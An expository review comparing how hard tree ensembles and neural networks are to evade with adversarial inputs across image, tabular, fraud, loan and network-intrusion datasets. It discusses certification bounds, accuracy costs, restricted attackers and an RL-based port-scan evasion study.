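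Recent work on robust trees has concentrated on tabular data, to which trees are better suited. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight training methods on six datasets, tuning each method for both accuracy and robustness. The contrast was greatest on payment fraud, where the L-infinity budget was only 0.00015.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
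| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees with max-min splits | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| Boosted stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein's method | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s |
| Ordinary random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
| Random forest with Groot, a robust split rule | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |

Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the most common class. The boosted stumps here have the same accuracy with and without an attack, but so would a model that always gave the same answer. That model would be useless for detecting fraud, so these accuracies alone don't show that the defence preserved the stumps' ability to do so.

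Robust training wasn't always necessary either. On data about wine, credit and incomes, some ordinary ensembles did about as well under attack as the robust ones once Gerlach and colleagues had tuned their settings for robustness. The budgets were small, however, since they chose each one to cost an ordinary random forest about a tenth of its accuracy. (The fraud forest lost far more in the final test, perhaps because its settings were different.)

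### Cheap proofs are not the same as robustness

The structure of trees does give them one clear advantage, because it lets people quickly work out how bad the worst case can be. For the robust model of 2s and 6s, Andriushchenko and Hein's bound gave a robust error of 4.1% in a tenth of a second, while the solver needed 2.6 minutes to find the exact 3.8%. For all ten digits, the bound took 4.6 seconds and the solver took 5.5 days.

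The bound tends to be tighter on robust models than on ordinary ones. If no allowed perturbation can move an input across a threshold, each tree has only one possible output, so the worst inputs for different trees can't conflict and the bound is exact. Training that moves thresholds away from the data therefore also makes the model easier to check.

Interval bound propagation, a method for networks, takes similarly little computation. It starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take and calculates the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. The ranges widen at each layer, so on most networks the final ranges are too wide to prove anything. Better checkers exist, but they can be very slow on large networks. In a tree ensemble, the only approximation comes from adding up the trees.

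A network can appear robust even when a checker cannot prove that it is. Melis and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples of MNIST digits, and it kept 93.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 0.3. But their checker could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds.

A model can also be easy to check but very fragile. On 2s and 6s with a budget of 0.3, boosted stumps have an exactly calculated robust error of 99.9% after ordinary training and 9.2% after robust training. The structure helps robustness only indirectly, by letting the defender compute the worst case fast enough to minimise it during training, so boosted trees trained in the ordinary way get none of that benefit.

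### The cost in accuracy

In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments, robust training added about six mistakes on 1,990 images of 2s and 6s. On the RNA data, it doubled the test error from 3.4% to 6.9% at a budget of only 0.025. Chen and colleagues trained for a budget of 0.2 on the same data and lost more accuracy, as the earlier table shows, although increasing the number of trees from 80 to 200 reduced the robust model's error from 12.0% to 7.5%. On the HIGGS particle data, their robust model's error was 29.1%, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary one. When Andriushchenko and Hein varied the budget on three datasets, accuracy generally fell as the budget grew, though it rose slightly over part of the range for sandals and sneakers.

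Certified networks also lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Melis and colleagues' certified network classified 53.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 73.6% for the adversarially trained network it learned from. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) likewise finds that certified networks still lose much more ordinary accuracy than adversarially trained ones.

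Some of this loss in accuracy is unavoidable for any kind of model. If two examples with different labels differ by less than $2\epsilon$ in every feature, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. Whatever label the model gives that point will be wrong for one of the two examples.

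## Comparisons on tabular and security data with a restricted attacker

Kantchelian and colleagues ranked trees below networks on images of digits, where the attacker could change every pixel. But people mostly use boosted trees on tables, whose columns measure different things. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank's loan data, which mix categories such as marital status with numbers such as income. An attacker can often change only some columns. A loan applicant, for instance, can overstate their income but can't edit the lender's own records.

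Attacks designed for images ignore limits on the values a feature can take. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), the standard HopSkipJump attack gave the categorical feature "State" values as high as 247,739, while a constrained version used only values the feature can take. A benchmark by He et al. for attacks on tabular data focuses on white-box gradient attacks, so it can't be used to compare trees with networks.

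### Closing one feature can reverse a ranking

Preventing an attacker from changing some features never makes a model easier to evade, but it can protect one model much more than another. For example, the two-tree toy detector and a linear detector that scores an input as $x_1+2x_2-1.1$ both give the input (0.8, 0.5) a score of 0.7. The table shows the smallest L-infinity change that evades each detector.

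| Features the attacker can change | Two trees | Linear detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | just over 0.2 | about 0.23 |
| Only $x_1$ | just over 0.2 | about 0.7 |
| Only $x_2$ | impossible | about 0.35 |

When the attacker can change both features, the trees are slightly easier to evade than the linear detector. If $x_1$ can't be changed, the attacker can still evade the linear detector but not the trees. If $x_2$ can't be changed, the trees are much easier to evade. Restricting the attacker therefore favours whichever model relies more on the features that can't be changed.

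### Network traffic with half the features closed

The strongest evidence that trees can be harder to evade than networks comes from *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard network traffic dataset. Each record uses 82 numbers to describe one flow, the exchange between two machines. The detectors were a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost model of 300 trees, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a small transformer for tables (FT-Transformer).

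The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features. These describe what the attacker's own machine sends and when, along with totals and rates for the whole flow. The other 40 stayed fixed, including the victim's replies, the protocol and the TCP flags (control markers in a packet's header).

The budget caps how far the attacker can move each open feature, measured in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale (an L-infinity distance). A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double or halve a typical open feature, and 0.5 lets them multiply or divide it by about five. Zaro regards 0.5 as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. After each change, the attack rounded whole-number features, kept values within the range of the training data and kept each minimum from exceeding the corresponding mean or maximum.

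All four detectors used a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic. The table shows the share of malicious flows they still caught, averaged over five random seeds.

| Attack | Budget | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Random noise | 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
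| PGD examples from another network | 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| White-box PGD | 0.5 | not applicable | not applicable | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| Score-based search | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Score-based search | 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Search using the trees' thresholds | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | not applicable | not applicable |

The score-based search, SimBA, moves one feature at a time up or down by the whole budget and keeps the change if it lowers the detection score. These jumps can skip over a narrow region where a tree ensemble's output differs. Zaro therefore added a search that reads the trees' thresholds and tries values on both sides of each, but it found few further evasions.

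The result for trees doesn't depend on either search, because Zaro also ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method with the same features off limits to the attacker. At a budget of 0.5, the solver proved that at least 98.8% of malicious flows could not evade the random forest through any allowed change, and that at least 99.3% could not evade XGBoost. At a budget of 0.2, the figures were 99.8% and 100.0%. In about 20,600 checks, the solver found 55 evasions and left 49 cases undecided.

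The XGBoost figures at a budget of 0.2 are slightly inconsistent: the threshold-based search left the model with 99.7% detection, but the solver certified 100.0%. No search can beat an exact solver on the same flows with the same limits, so something must have differed. Rounding and reordering may have pushed a few altered values outside the budget. The gap of 0.3 percentage points is far too small to affect the comparison with the networks.

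At 0.5, the exact search and the successful attacks on the networks together prove that the trees were harder to evade than these two networks. The networks may be even weaker than they appear. SimBA did more damage than white-box PGD, which suggests that PGD, with only ten steps, missed some evasions. (SimBA's test set also had a larger share of two rare kinds of attack, on which the networks were least robust, so the two results aren't fully comparable.)

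Random noise barely affected the networks. Their losses therefore came from the direction of the attack, not from the size of the changes alone.

At a budget of 0.2, the gap between trees and networks was much smaller. But the 90.9% and 94.6% are still overall shares, and they mostly reflect two common kinds of flooding attack. When Zaro gave each kind of attack equal weight and took the worst result for budgets up to 0.2, the random forest kept 99.5% and XGBoost 99.4%, compared with 84.7% for the 1D-CNN and 88.4% for the FT-Transformer.

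### Checks on the traffic result

Many of the altered flows couldn't have come from real traffic. For example, a flow's bytes per second should equal its total bytes divided by its duration, but an attack that changes each number separately makes them inconsistent. Zaro checked eight such rules and found that 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke the ones that applied, depending on the attack and budget. Recalculating the linked features after every step made little difference. Under SimBA with a budget of 0.5, detection was 99.7% for the random forest, 99.4% for XGBoost, 20.7% for the 1D-CNN and 65.6% for the FT-Transformer. The recalculated flows obey only the eight rules, so there may still be no sequence of packets that would produce them.

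A random split also puts flows from the same session into both the training and test data, so a model could do well by recognising near-copies. Zaro therefore trained on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested on the rest. Under the worst of the attacks with budgets up to 0.2, detection was 98.5% for the random forest, 98.2% for XGBoost and 80.3% for the 1D-CNN. The trees still did better than the 1D-CNN, whose detection rate fell more than theirs.

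The lead was much smaller on a second traffic dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For budgets up to 0.2, the random forest kept 99.8%, XGBoost 99.1% and the 1D-CNN 96.3%. Zaro didn't run the exact search on this dataset or report results for the larger budget, where the big difference appeared on the first dataset.

### Do the trees rely on closed features?

Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits use the victim's replies and the TCP flags, which the attacker can't change, but didn't test this. The same restriction applied to attacks on the networks, so the explanation works only if the trees rely on these features more than the networks do. This is plausible because a tree learner picks one feature for each split and can ignore others that carry the same information, whereas a network usually gives some weight to all of them. When attacking a network, the attacker can therefore combine small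 effects from the 42 features it can change.

The quickest test would be to run the exact search on the existing trees with no limit on the budget, letting the open features take any value in the training range. If the trees still detected nearly all the malicious flows, the closed features alone would be enough to classify those flows. If detection fell sharply, the trees must have relied on the open features too, with thresholds that changes within a budget of 0.5 couldn't cross.

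A fuller test would retrain all four models on the 42 open features and attack them again. The trees should lose their lead if Zaro is right. If they kept it, something else would have to explain it, such as a wide gap between harmless and malicious traffic in the open features. Retraining on 42 features chosen at random would also help, since having fewer features could itself change how robust a model is.

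Testing the existing models against an attacker who can change all 82 features would be less informative. Letting the attacker change more features can only lower detection, so a drop for the trees would mean little unless it was larger than the drop for the networks.

### Loans, phishing pages and intensive care

The ranking is much less consistent in Djilani and colleagues' study, which also provided the transfer results on tables described earlier. The direct attacks had the same budget of 0.5 and the same rules, one of which was that a web address can't be shorter than the host name inside it. On the loan data, 19 features under the lender's control stayed fixed. (The paper gives the total number of features as 28 in one place and 47 in another. Since 47 less 19 is 28, the attacker probably had 28 open features.)

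The table shows each model's recall before and after the attack.

| Model | Loans | Phishing pages | Intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| RLN network | 68.1% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 10.6% | 77.5% → 60.9% |
| STG network | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet network | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
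| TabTransformer network | 70.2% → 5.6% | 93.6% → 8.3% | 75.5% → 46.0% |
| VIME network | 67.1% → 2.8% | 92.5% → 47.1% | 72.3% → 50.3% |

XGBoost kept more recall than four of the five networks on loans, three on phishing pages and only one on intensive care. The random forest did better than RLN on loans but far worse on intensive care. The networks also varied widely. On loans, STG kept 52.6% and RLN kept nothing, a wider gap than the one between XGBoost and any network in the table. Whether a model is a network is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand this attack.

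The study's two pre-trained networks, TabPFN and TabICL, have usable gradients, but on these data they were about as easy to fool as XGBoost, which has none. On the intensive care data, for example, they kept 30.8% and 30.5%.

### What recall leaves out

The measure that Djilani and colleagues call robust accuracy is actually recall. The positive cases are defaulted loans, phishing pages and patients who died. Recall does not count false alarms, so a model can score well by labelling too many cases positive. In an extra test on home-owners' credit records, an adversarially trained TabNet scored 100% with and without an attack because it labelled every record positive.

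This affects the comparison on intensive care data. The study's precision and recall figures imply that XGBoost wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the survivors, and the random forest about a twentieth. A model that flags so many patients can give those who died scores well above its threshold, so the attacker has to lower the scores further to get below it. Part of XGBoost's lead over the random forest may come from the difference in their thresholds. Zaro avoided this problem by giving all the detectors the same target false-alarm rate.

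The attack was also weaker on trees, where it could use only the genetic search. On networks, the search only had to improve on the gradient attack's results, and on the loan data it cut TabTransformer's recall from 36.9% to 5.6%. Djilani and colleagues found that running the search for longer mattered most on the phishing data and for the tree ensembles, so the ensembles are probably easier to evade than the table suggests.

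On the loan data, adversarial examples made against VIME and transferred to the random forest reduced its recall to 6.5%. Most of the forest's apparent lead over TabTransformer was therefore due to the search missing evasions.

### When an attack fools everything

The label-only attack of Kazoom and colleagues worked as well against simpler models as against boosted trees and TabPFN. On credit card approvals, it succeeded on 97.4% of inputs against logistic regression, 95.7% against a single decision tree, 95.9% against a random forest and 95.8% against XGBoost. The rates on a dataset of forest types were similar. On the other three datasets, the attack succeeded on every input against every model.

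The success rates may be almost equal because the attack made changes large enough to fool any model, rather than because trees, linear models and networks are equally brittle. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the changes, only a step size of 0.1 and a limit of ten iterations. Ten steps of 0.1 could move a feature scaled from 0 to 1 across its whole range. The attack also begins by widening its search until it finds a different label, with no stated limit on the distance. Changes large enough to fool every model would produce almost equal success rates even if the models' minimal perturbations were very different.

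Some of the successful attacks may not have caused errors. One dataset describes a balance scale by the weight and distance on each side, and the task is to predict which way it tips. Moving a weight can make the scale tip the other way, in which case a model that changes its answer is right. The same is true of a dataset of finished games of noughts and crosses, where changing one square can change whether there is a winning line.

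Kazoom and colleagues also list the results of an earlier black-box attack on the credit data, which fooled a linear support vector machine on 86% of inputs, a deep network on 61% and a decision tree on 32%. The tree looks the most robust under that attack but as fragile as the other models under the newer one. The newer attack can't be used to rank the models because it succeeds against all of them, and the earlier attack's lower success rate on the tree may only mean that it is less suited to trees.

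### An attacker who can only change how to scan

In the experiments so far, the attacker edits a record after the event. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) instead sent real packets to a small computer running a detector. A port scan sends many probes to a machine to find open entry points. For each probe, the attacker could choose only the delay before it, the TCP flags and the payload size, which gave 1,250 combinations. The detector calculated 154 features from the resulting traffic.

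XGBoost detected 99.8% of an ordinary scan, a 1D-CNN 98.0% and a fully connected network 91.1%. The attacker then learned to evade detection by trial and error, with a reward whenever the detector classified a probe as normal. The table shows how often its probes went undetected by the end of training, depending on how many of the detector's features the attacker could see.

| Detector | No features visible | Top 20 visible | All visible |
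| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| 1D-CNN | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Fully connected network | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

An attacker can ignore any features it sees, so seeing them can't make a detector harder to evade. XGBoost looks the most robust when the attacker sees some or all of the features, but the lower evasion rates must come from the learning algorithm handling that information badly. The best result against XGBoost is a better guide to how easily an attacker can evade it. A simpler learner, which tracked only the average reward of each combination, got 97.4% of its probes past XGBoost, 99.8% past the 1D-CNN and 98.1% past the fully connected network, though North and colleagues ran it only once per detector.

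XGBoost was about as easy to evade as the networks, even though the attacker could change only three settings. This doesn't contradict Zaro's certified result, because the two attackers were restricted differently. The scanner could change the TCP flags, which the attacker in the other experiment couldn't, and its changes had no size limit. Each setting can also affect many of the 154 features, since the detector keeps statistics over periods of up to a minute.

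Some probes evaded the detector but gave the attacker no information about the target. Against XGBoost, the learner with visible features often chose a probe that imitates a reply to a connection request. North and colleagues could check 5,940 of these probes, and the target answered all of them the same way, whether the port was open or closed. XGBoost is still vulnerable, because the learner with no visible features mostly used ordinary connection requests, which do reveal open ports.

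### What could explain the conflicting results

Another traffic study found almost the reverse of Zaro's ranking. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues trained a random forest that classified traffic from connected devices with 99.98% accuracy. Adversarial examples made on a neural network with a budget of 0.01 lowered its accuracy by 73 percentage points. The network was still 95.5% accurate when attacked directly with the same budget. The study tested the forest only on transferred examples, so an attack designed for it could have lowered its accuracy further.

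| Study | What the attacker could change | Attack on trees | Harder to evade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zaro | 42 of 82 features | exact search | trees |
| Raj and colleagues | all 30 features | transferred examples | network |
| Djilani and colleagues | some features, under rules | genetic search | varied |
| North and colleagues | three settings of a probe | trial and error | little difference |
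| Kazoom and colleagues | features, under rules | label-only search | little difference |

One obvious possible explanation is which features the attacker can change. Raj and colleagues let the attacker alter the flow's ID, port numbers and timestamp. A forest can learn that an attack ran between two particular times, so a small change to the timestamp can move the flow outside that window. Zaro removed all these features before training. But none of these studies varies which features the attacker can change while keeping the data and models the same, so the effect of the restriction on the ranking is unknown. North and colleagues varied what the attacker could see, but not what it could change.

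Feature scaling could matter as much. Raj and colleagues measured the attacker's changes in units of standard deviation, without taking logarithms of the features first. Suppose most connections last less than a second but a few last many minutes, and the standard deviation is 60 seconds. A budget of 0.01 then allows a change of 0.6 seconds, enough to make one typical connection look like another. A forest can still split at 0.1 seconds, because rescaling a feature doesn't change which groups a split can produce. For a network, all durations below one second fall within 0.02 units of each other, so it may learn to ignore those differences and lose little accuracy when an attacker changes them.

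A logarithmic scale spreads out short durations, and an attacker has to change them by a large factor to use up the same budget. Scaling could therefore favour networks in one study and trees in the other. Running both scalings on the same traffic would be a simple test of this, but neither study did so.

The two studies also count different errors. Raj and colleagues' models had to distinguish 12 types of traffic, so mistaking one kind of scan for another counted as an error. For Zaro's detectors, only malicious traffic classified as harmless counted. A forest could therefore do badly on the first measure and still detect nearly all malicious traffic.

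No model except STG kept much recall on the loans, perhaps because the classes are poorly separated. Before any attack, all the models missed about a third of the bad loans, so many of the ones they caught were probably near the boundary. But good separation isn't enough to make a model robust, since XGBoost caught 97.4% of the phishing pages before the attack and 16.3% after it. The datasets also differ in features, rules and class balance, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of separation.

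Some studies vary the strength of the attack. Zaro compared several attacks and budgets on the same models, and Djilani and colleagues ran their search for longer. A weak attack can't explain Zaro's result for trees, because the solver covered every allowed change. It also can't explain why Raj and colleagues' forest did worse than their network, since the forest faced the weaker attack, although the network might also have lost more under a stronger one. A weak attack could explain part of the trees' advantage on the loan data.

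Model size is the hardest of these to assess. Zaro's networks were small and trained for only ten passes through the data, and Zaro acknowledges that stronger ones might behave differently. Djilani and colleagues took their conventional models from a benchmark that had searched 100 settings for each, but the best settings for accuracy may not be the best for robustness. Neither study varied model size while keeping everything else the same. The difference between trees and networks is therefore confounded with differences in size, tuning and training time.
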